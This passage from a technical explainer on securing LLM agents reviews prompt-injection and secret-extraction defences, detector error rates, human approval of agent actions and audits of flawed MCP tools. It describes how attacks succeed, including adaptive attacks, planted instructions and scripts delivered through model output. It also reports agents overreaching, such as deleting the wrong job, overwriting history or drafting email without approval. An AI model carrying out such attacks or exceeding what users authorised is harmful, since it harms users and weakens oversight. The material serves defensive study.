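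Wang and colleagues then tested two kinds of adapted attack. The ones they wrote by hand succeeded at most 1% of the time. A stronger automated attack, from the same line of work as Nasr and colleagues' study, succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 93% to 99% against four other defences and 100% with no defence. Wang and colleagues consider this attacker's knowledge of the system unrealistic but useful as a worst case. The two results show how much a defence's measured performance depends on the effort put into the attack.

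None of these studies used DataFilter on output, where it could also introduce errors because it writes its own version of the text. Early versions sometimes removed an instruction and then made up a continuation. Cleaning a whole structured record could break its syntax, so the final system parses the record and cleans each value separately. If the keyboard shop cleaned the assistant's answers this way, the result would still be model output, and an order number might have changed, so the shop would need the same checks at each sink.

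### An allow-list written in a prompt

The full results of the April 2026 TicketOracle tests by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian show how much a rule in a prompt depends on the model. No code enforced the list of permitted addresses. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded:

| Model | Check a port | Read user records | Make a change | Make a change, empty reply | Planted review, no list | Planted review, list in prompt |
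|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four columns show direct requests made without the list in the prompt. All of these requests failed once the list was added. Resistance to one attack did not reliably predict resistance to another. Without the list, Qwen and DeepSeek obeyed most direct requests but ignored the planted review, while GPT-oss never disclosed the user records when asked directly but obeyed the review half the time. The list appeared to protect GPT-oss, but not Llama, from the review, though the review's wording also changed.

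The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of experiments, even if the attempts were independent. Claude's refusals grew shorter as the shared conversation went on, which suggests that earlier answers influenced later ones. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the model repeated the result to the user, so the totals could leave out requests that the model made without repeating the result.

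Prompt rules also fell short in a case outside the laboratory. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, reports that a company's support assistant kept its prompt secret but disclosed internal procedures and details of its tools, and recommends filtering the output.

### Searching replies for known secrets

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested an output filter of this kind in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three invented secrets, such as a login token, in a model's prompt. An automated attacker tried to extract them in rounds of ten attempts, using the replies to adjust later ones. The researchers compared nine configurations under more than 20,000 attacks.

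They scored each reply by how much it disclosed, and a score of 0.9 out of 1 usually meant all three secrets. The attacker needed this many rounds to reach that score:

| Defence | Acts on | Rounds to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a model that screen each message | Input | 39 |
| Security rules | Prompt | 49 |
| Marks around the user's text | Prompt | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | Prompt | 247 |
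| Security rules at both ends | Prompt | 277 |
| Search of replies for text from the prompt | Output | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these together | All three | Not reached in 500 |

The other two configurations were the unprotected model, which disclosed everything almost at once, and a combination of all the defences except the output filter. These defences had failed separately but did much better together. The combination leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and no leak scored high enough to contain a secret.

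The researchers report that the two configurations with the output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. They ran each configuration three times with 5,000 attacks per run, which would make 30,000 in all, so the 15,000 may count only one configuration.

This result is partly due to the test's design. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the prompt, and the scoring counted a reply as a leak if it contained a secret, the assistant's name or a long enough phrase from the prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded secret could pass the filter and also score as no leak. The test also contained only attacks, so it didn't measure the false-alarm rate. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

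Even so, if the code searches every reply correctly, the filter guarantees that no reply can deliver a listed string in its exact form, however the attacker got the model to write it. This guarantee depends on having a list of the secrets to look for, which makes the filter itself a value check on replies about to go to a user. Without the list, the filter would have no reliable way to distinguish a login token from an order number, since both can be strings of letters and digits. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts, which leaves the model nothing to disclose in any form.

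### Rules enforced outside the model

Ordinary code can enforce a rule on tool calls without having to recognise an attack. In Narisetty and colleagues' small test of Progent, the attack success rate fell from 19.0% to 1.9% in a simulated bank and from 58.3% to 10.8% in a simulated chat workplace. The third simulated workplace added little evidence, because the agent there mostly answered questions and ignored the planted text even without a defence.

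An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 3.7% of the time in the bank and 4.2% in the chat workplace. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against detectors, because the models and the strength of the attacks differed. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one handwritten attack, and they leave open whether an attacker could reach a harmful goal using only permitted calls. At the keyboard shop, an undeserved refund of 5 on O'Brien's own order would be such a call.

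### The arithmetic of misses and false alarms

A detector that catches most attacks and rarely flags harmless text can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 texts a day, 10 of which contain an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. On an average day it catches 9.5 of the 10 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

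In general, if b is the share of texts that contain an attack, d the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless texts flagged, the share of alarms that are real is:

```
      d × b
-----------------
d × b + f × (1 − b)
```

All the rates in this table are invented:

| Attacks in 10,000 texts | Share caught (d) | Harmless texts flagged (f) | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
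|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 0.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% | 0.1 | 500 | 2% |
| 500 | 95% | 1% | 25 | 95 | 83% |

The third detector misses the fewest attacks in this comparison but would probably be unusable, because 98% of its alarms are false. The result in the last row is much better only because attacks are common there, which Chen and colleagues' data suggest would be unusual. They started with about 1.09 million pages that a classifier or a set of patterns had already flagged as suspicious, and a panel of three models classified only 5.3% of them as containing a real attack. The share among ordinary pages is presumably much lower.

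False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent reads ten texts and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost 10% of harmless tasks will stop. In Liu's test, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo results, which was enough to stop 69% of the tasks.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each new text has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one text will often resist a similar one. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so repetition greatly increased the risk, but by less than the simple formula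 predicts.

Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were unrelated, but detectors trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that combining detectors did not solve the problem. Using two detectors can also nearly double the false alarms.

Bound SQL parameters avoid the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. A bound value cannot change the command, however many times an attacker tries, and a legitimate name such as O'Brien is not flagged as an attack.

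### What a general filter is good for

Some harmful text has no special characters to encode and no command to block. If the assistant insults O'Brien or gives dangerous advice, correct HTML encoding still displays it. A person or a classifier has to judge the meaning, and a classifier can judge more replies than people could read. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, describes output checks that range from keyword lists to trained classifiers. These checks can stop a harmful reply even when the request that caused it got past an earlier check.

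General filters are also useful for catching disclosures. Code can search replies for known secrets, as in Deep and colleagues' test, or for strings in a recognisable form, such as payment card numbers. A classifier may also catch a confidential passage that the model has reworded, but with less certainty than an exact match.

A filter can help when the output goes to a person or another model. Progent's rules apply to actions, so they don't stop a planted instruction from producing a misleading summary. A developer also can't encode a summary so that a second model will treat it only as data. A detector can reduce both risks. Liu recommends choosing one trained on similar text, testing it on the agent's own tool results, and counting how many harmless tasks it stops.

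Filters are also useful for monitoring, where a false alarm takes a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt a customer. Chen and colleagues used a filter this way to build their collection. The classifier in a working browser agent flagged about 603,000 pages in just over a year, and the researchers added a sample of pages picked out by patterns. The panel judged that 58,036 of all these pages contained real attacks. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that detectors have some practical value because they block unsophisticated attacks.

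The shop has to decide what happens after each alarm. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends specifying whether a filter applies to prompts, replies or both, which risks it covers, its threshold and what the application does when it blocks something. For an abusive reply, the shop might show a standard apology and offer a conversation with an employee. For a suspected planted instruction, it might let the assistant continue with the refund tool switched off and record the text for review. Customers could then continue their conversations despite 100 false alarms a day.

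## Studies of human approval

A refund of 40 on O'Brien's order can pass every automatic check at the keyboard shop even if the shop only wants to post a new key. Similarly, an email can have a valid address and correctly encoded text, yet the user may never have meant to send it. Whether these actions are right depends on what somebody intends. Encoders, path checks and database lookups don't have that information, but a person can supply it when asked for approval.

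Code can reliably decide when to ask for human approval. If every refund above 10 has to wait for an employee, it waits whatever the model writes. But the employee's answer is a judgement, and the same person might approve a request in the morning and refuse an identical one after lunch. Requiring approval therefore guarantees only that the action doesn't run until somebody agrees to it, and how much protection this adds depends on how people answer.

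Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because they ask for approval so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a computer cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which was a guess that only the user could check.

### How often people accept

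According to the same article, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are for routine commands. Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests and should refuse 20. A user who makes no mistakes approves 98%. A user who approves 97% may have refused all 20 bad requests and 10 harmless ones, or refused 30 harmless ones and approved every bad one.

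Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may well read plans more closely, but they also expect to revise them, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that they noticed a danger.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program.

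Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that some experienced users supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it, rather than approving each action. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This higher rate is weak evidence that they were watching for dangerous actions, because the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. Watching and interrupting can work for a long series of edits, but a payment may be complete before anyone can react.

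### Experiments with requests that people should refuse

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

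The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The test didn't measure any slower decline in attention over months of real work.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have refused. Anthropic sells the product and used the result to support a change to it. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is low enough that a developer shouldn't rely on approval alone to stop dangerous commands.

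People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

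One group decided on every action. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven unnecessary ones, because a model had already approved the other eight. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They then decided on the actions for which they had chosen "ask". The table shows how often people approved each unnecessary action when asked:

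| Unnecessary action | Asked about everything | Asked after a model's review | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
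| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The first group blocked about 60% of the unnecessary actions, perhaps because the descriptions were clear and the session was short. Some approvals may also have been right, since Yan counts any action the task didn't call for as overreach, and many people would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight.

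The second group received fewer requests than the first but blocked slightly fewer unnecessary actions, so having fewer requests didn't visibly improve people's judgement. However, the study took only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that ran in this group. The approval rates are hard to compare directly, because anyone who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, since the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with the first group's 32%, even if the four people who weren't asked about the lounge pass had all refused it. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the experiment doesn't establish why they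 approved more.

### What users report about their habits

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was too small to be reliable. Reviewing the code afterwards can miss a harmful action, since a command can delete data or disclose a password without changing the code.

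Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among these developers, 70% often did so for some kind of action, compared with 43% of the others. Frequent users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but a clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

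Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without checking closely, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused the difference.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which 107 software practitioners described how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed for the same study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

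But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it gives little protection against a harmful request that looks routine. Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give them enough information to judge; some reports involved both problems. The collection can't show how often a person prevented damage, because people don't file reports when no damage occurs.

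### Browser warnings and habituation

Results for browser warnings are more encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that secures connections to websites, and 70.2% of Chrome's.

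WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers' two explanations for the last figure. Users may have been ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome may have been showing too many invalid ones. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Code's 97% figure.

A browser warning usually advises people to stop, while an agent usually asks to do something the user wants done, and it may ask dozens of times a day. People are therefore more likely to get used to saying yes, so the low rates for malware warnings probably don't apply to agents.

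Habituation is the psychological term for a response that weakens with repetition. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found in *Tuning out security warnings* that people heeded permission warnings substantially less over three weeks. The decline was much slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who became used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the two looked different or required different responses. If a coding agent uses the same dialog box to ask permission to run a test and to delete a database, approving hundreds of tests may make the user more likely to approve the deletion.

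### Designing the request

Approval requests should be rare and come only after the automatic checks, so that a tired employee never has the chance to approve a refund of 400 on an order of 40. A sandbox can remove many more, since an agent doesn't need permission for commands whose effects stay inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced requests by 84% in the company's own use. The studies of habituation suggest that people will judge the remaining requests better, but Anthropic's figure doesn't measure this, and Yan's short experiment found no such improvement.

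Approval also has to come before the action and cover its details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in an argument, and that a request that arrives after an irreversible action is only a notification. An employee could reasonably approve a plan to "refund O'Brien for the missing key" without knowing that the model would enter the wrong amount. Users may also prefer to be asked during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end.

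The employee at the keyboard shop might see this:

```
Refund:            40.00 to the card used for order 7715
Customer:          O'Brien
Paid:              40.00
Already refunded:  0.00
Customer wrote:    "There's a key missing from my keyboard."
```

The code fills in the first four lines from the tool call and the shop's records, and copies the last from O'Brien's message. It leaves out the model's summary, which could contain the same mistake as the call. For an email, the screen should show the full address, the text and any attachments. For a file change, it should show the resolved path and a diff. Outside text can make an approval screen misleading, so the page should encode it and keep it visibly separate from the facts the code supplies.

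Shell commands are harder to display usefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file. Long commands can be hard to understand even when shown in full. A narrow tool such as `print_label(name)` makes both the approval and the automatic check easier.

The code should then bind the approval to the exact action:

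1. Before asking, it saves the tool's name, all the arguments and the identity of the user, and gives this record a number.
2. It builds the approval screen from the saved record.
3. When the employee approves, it repeats the value check and runs the saved call, without asking the model to write the call again.
4. It marks the approval as used, so the same approval can't authorise a second refund.

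Any change to the recipient, amount or text requires a new request. For a script, the saved record also needs a fingerprint of the file (a short value calculated from its contents), because the file could otherwise change between the approval and the run. The same gap exists between checking a path and opening it.

Making an action reversible can often replace asking a person to approve it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and actions that run in stages. An assistant could save an email as a draft for the user to send, or move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. The shop could hold approved refunds for an hour before paying them. In Anthropic's February study, Claude classified only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public API as irreversible. If that estimate is even roughly right, irreversibility is a reason to require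 approval for only a small share of those actions.

But undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure but often missed those that didn't, while remaining confident in their checks. Deleting a message also can't make an outsider forget the password in it, so disclosing private information needs a check beforehand.

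Permissions that outlast a single action also need care. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, so that an agent doesn't try a slightly different command for the same purpose. Users should also be able to withdraw permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, couldn't withdraw its access to a folder within an existing session. They tested the product in May and June, so it may have changed.

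### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests with a classifier, in a feature called auto mode. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. Fixed rules still allow some actions, such as reading files and editing those in the current project. Most other actions go to the classifier, a model that checks whether they are dangerous and whether the user has authorised them.

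The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter that errs on the side of blocking passes anything suspicious to a slower stage that reasons about it. Both stages read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Excluding the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and excluding the tools' results keeps out instructions planted in them. But without those results, the classifier can't tell whether a job number came from a real search or the agent invented it.

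When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

In tests described in Anthropic's article on building auto mode, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier is therefore weakest at judging what the user intended, which approval was supposed to establish.

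The best argument for auto mode is that real users aren't careful reviewers either. The experiment with 1,053 testers and Anthropic's analysis of actual sessions that its safety system had flagged both support this. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The session comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

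Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against its models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode. The attacks were also written against an older model, and nobody adapted them to the new system.

Automatic approval also saves time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Auto mode is a clear improvement for a programmer who would otherwise switch off all the checks, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could be worse for someone who actually reads every request. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

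Users also need to know when a model is answering approval requests for them. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen the "Needs approval" setting. A draft is easy to delete, but the setting's name suggested that a person would decide. They also found that commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent approval requests and an automatic reviewer that users had little control over.

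Another approach is to predict each user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents an early design based on a survey of 205 people, who decided whether an agent could use or share their data in imagined situations. A system that learned from real clicks would face the problem that Salerno and colleagues identify, because it could learn a tired user's habit of approving everything.

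A classifier like Anthropic's would suit the keyboard shop less than it suits a programmer. A programmer usually has authority over the project, so a clear instruction can settle whether an action is allowed. O'Brien can clearly ask for a refund of 40 but has no authority to grant it. Michael and Roesner make the same point about customer service agents in general, which can't let a user's wishes determine that user's permissions. The shop could let a classifier hold a suspicious refund of 5 for an employee to examine, but a refund of 40 should wait for the employee even if the classifier doesn't flag it.

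## Audits and disclosed faults in deployed systems

An employee who approves a refund relies on the refund tool to do only what the request describes. Many published tools can do more, because they pass a model's arguments to a shell, a file system or a network function without a suitable check. Researchers have found these flaws by auditing many programs, and others have been disclosed individually. A disclosed flaw often has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

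### A scan of 39,884 MCP servers

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to search MCP servers for command injection, SSRF and path traversal. They collected 47,647 public repositories and kept only servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, which left 39,884.

VIPER-MCP first traces each tool's arguments through the source code, without running it. It raises an alert if an argument can reach a dangerous function with no recognised check on the way. It then starts the server, connects it to a model and sends the model requests in ordinary language, adjusting them after each failure. It confirms a flaw only if the model calls the tool, the harmful value reaches the dangerous function and the call has a visible effect.

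The scan confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time of publication: 34 command injections, 24 path traversals and nine cases of SSRF. In two cases that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the model at first replaced the harmful value with an ordinary one. A developer who tried a few hostile requests might have concluded that these tools were safe, but the model's substitution was the only protection, and another model might have passed the value on unchanged.

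In a separate test on 260 servers, VIPER-MCP found a flaw in 120 of the 130 vulnerable ones and raised no false alarms on the other 130. The miss rate of 7.7% makes the tool look more accurate than it is, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed ten of the other 63, or 16%. It missed the ten because it doesn't look for their kinds of flaw, such as SQL injection.

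The scan found 106 new flaws across 39,884 servers, or about one for every 376 servers. The true rate of vulnerable servers is probably higher, though the scan data can't be used to estimate by how much. The scan covered only three kinds of flaw and left out those already known. It also couldn't confirm flaws in servers that needed an unavailable outside service, or flaws that the model's requests never triggered.

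Sun and colleagues also compare three common defences in the servers' source code: passing a command's arguments as a list, accepting only values on an allow-list, and canonicalising a path before confining it to a folder. They consider the first the strongest because it removes the opportunity for injection. An allow-list has to be complete, and a path check has to come after every change to the path. The researchers based this ranking on how the defences work and didn't measure how often each one failed. Developers can't always use the strongest defence, because passing arguments as a list protects a shell command but can't stop a file tool from opening the wrong file.

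They also suggest that the MCP framework could reject any argument that matches a known attack pattern. That would be a general filter, and they didn't test it.

### Running the tools with hostile values

The figure that circulated in October 2026, 253 flaws in MCP servers, came from a second audit, by Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026). In *ToFu*, they note that a schema often types a path, a web address and an SQL query all as strings. They conclude that "there is no universal sanitizer even for inputs sharing the same primitive type", so their program, ToFu, chooses its tests by what each argument means.

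In ToFu, a model reads the tool's description and picks suitable tests from a set of 74. If the description says that a path stays inside the workspace, for example, ToFu tries paths that lead elsewhere and records which files the tool opens. It tries many variations for 60 seconds per tool, making the calls itself rather than prompting a model to make them. Ordinary code then checks whether the tool's behaviour contradicted its description.

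Ananto and colleagues began with 13,875 records of MCP projects. They discarded those with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, and many more that they couldn't build or run. This left 273 servers. ToFu reported 508 possible flaws in them, of which the researchers rejected 103 as harmless and 152 as duplicates. These are the remaining 253:

| Flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Outside text returned without escaping | 115 |
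| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data sent out | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

Log injection lets outside text add a false entry to a program's log, for instance by including a line break. The log is another destination with its own special characters.

The largest group, with 115 cases, is harder to interpret. An MCP server usually returns text to an application, which may give it to a model, store it or display it on a page. Escaping that text for HTML on the server would repeat the mistake of magic quotes, which was to prepare every value for one destination. Some of these cases may therefore be better described as places where a later page needs to encode the text. The other 138 cases don't raise this difficulty.

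The flaws affected 118 of the 273 servers, or 43%. The researchers could test only servers that ran on their machine, usually without a login, so 43% isn't a rate for all MCP servers either. Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on the 273 servers, and it confirmed exploits in 11. Four of those were in tools meant to run whatever code they receive, which most people wouldn't count as a flaw. The other seven are 2.6% of the servers, almost ten times the rate in the scan of 39,884. The two runs used different settings, and the larger one counted only new flaws, but the choice of servers probably explains much of the difference.

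The choice of scanner matters too. The next table shows how many of the 273 servers each one flagged. Ananto and colleagues checked ToFu's findings by hand but not those of the other tools:

| Scanner | How it works | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Runs each tool with hostile values | 118 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reviews each tool | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | Applies general security rules to source code | 95 | 56 |
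| ToolFuzz | Tests whether an agent can use the tool correctly | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, first stage | Traces arguments through source code | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Examines descriptions and compares them with the code | 46 | 23 |

At least one scanner flagged 206 of the servers. Many of the scanners' disagreements arise because they look for different things. Some of Cisco's patterns match words that describe a powerful tool, such as one for sending email, whether or not the tool checks its arguments. ToFu found nothing in a server for Google Workspace, but only one of that server's tools worked without a Google account.

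Ananto and colleagues also tried applying all 74 tests to every tool. The number of reports more than doubled, and on the tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. This version also found 13 real flaws that the normal version had missed. The experiment concerns testing software, not protecting it, but it shows how many false reports applying every rule to every value can produce.

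### Flaws in LLM projects and in one agent

Unvalidated model output accounts for a small share of the known flaws in software built around language models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied 529 reported flaws in 77 open-source projects, including agent frameworks, chat interfaces and programs that run models. They attribute 24 of these, or 4.5%, to a program that trusted what a model had generated:

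| Where the output went | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Program code or a shell command | 11 |
| A database query | 5 |
| Files | 4 |
| A web page | 3 |
| A request to a web address | 1 |

Most of the others were familiar flaws that an attacker could exploit without using a model. Path traversal accounted for 121 of them. A developer who secures only the model's output would leave these flaws open.

The sample also depends on which projects people chose to examine. Two thirds of the reports came from huntr, a site that rewards people for reporting flaws, so projects that attract such people will appear worse than projects that nobody examines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep other flaws private.

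One audit looked much more closely at a single program, OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands, edit files and send messages. Its developers published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recovered the faulty code for 446 of them.

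The most common weakness was a way around an authorisation check, with 77 advisories, more than path traversal (31) and command injection (30) combined. Another 15 advisories involved following a symbolic link to the wrong place, and ten involved a gap between checking something and using it. A check on the text of an argument would miss these faults, because the text can be ordinary.

Another 16 advisories concerned incomplete deny-lists, in which a program listed what it would refuse and left something out. The advisories show that such lists do fail in deployed software, but not how often, because nobody counted the deny-lists that worked.

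General code scanners found few of OpenClaw's flaws. Of the 217 advisories that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing, Semgrep detected 21.7% and CodeQL 13.8%. The researchers then added rules for the operations that agents perform, based only on earlier advisories, and the rates rose to 66.8% and 75.1%. Semgrep's detections of symbolic-link flaws rose from none to 13 of 15. Even the better scanner found only half of the incomplete deny-lists, because a scanner can detect a missing path-resolution step from the code alone but needs a separate record of what a list should contain to detect a missing entry.

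The scoring was generous because it counted an alarm anywhere in a file that the developers later repaired as a detection. The new rules also raised many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 alarms on OpenClaw's current code and found only six real problems.

### Faults at particular sinks

**Web pages.** The demonstration on DeepSeek's chat page shows why checking the user's message isn't enough. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the message contained no readable HTML, but the model's answer included HTML with a script. The page ran the script, which could read the user's login token. Encoding or sanitising the reply would have prevented this, however the HTML came about. The script ran in the session of the person who typed the message, but if an application saved such a reply in a support ticket and displayed it unencoded, the script would run for any employee who opened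 the ticket. LoLLMs-WebUI, another chat interface, had the same fault (CVE-2024-1602) because it displayed replies without escaping them.

LangChain includes a component that answers questions from a graph database, which stores records as a network of linked items. A model wrote the query in a language called Cypher, and the component ran it without validation (CVE-2024-8309), so an attacker who influenced the model could read or change data. Wang and colleagues classify this as SQL injection, but the model wrote the whole command, and there may have been no separate value to bind as a parameter. The suitable remedy is therefore to restrict what the database account can read and change.

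LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, passed Python code written by a model straight to the function that executes it (CVE-2023-39662). Encoding can't help here because the program is supposed to run the text as code. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of validation and of a sandbox. A sandbox is the more dependable of these two safeguards.

The server lanhu-mcp has a tool for project messages that takes a web address, which the schema requires to be a string. The tool extracts a project number from the address and joins it to a file path. The developer expected digits but never checked for them, so the extracted text could be a path leading out of the folder. Checking the web address wouldn't necessarily help, because the address as a whole can be well formed even when the extracted part is a path. The code needs to confirm that the extracted part is a whole number, which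 rules out slashes and double dots.

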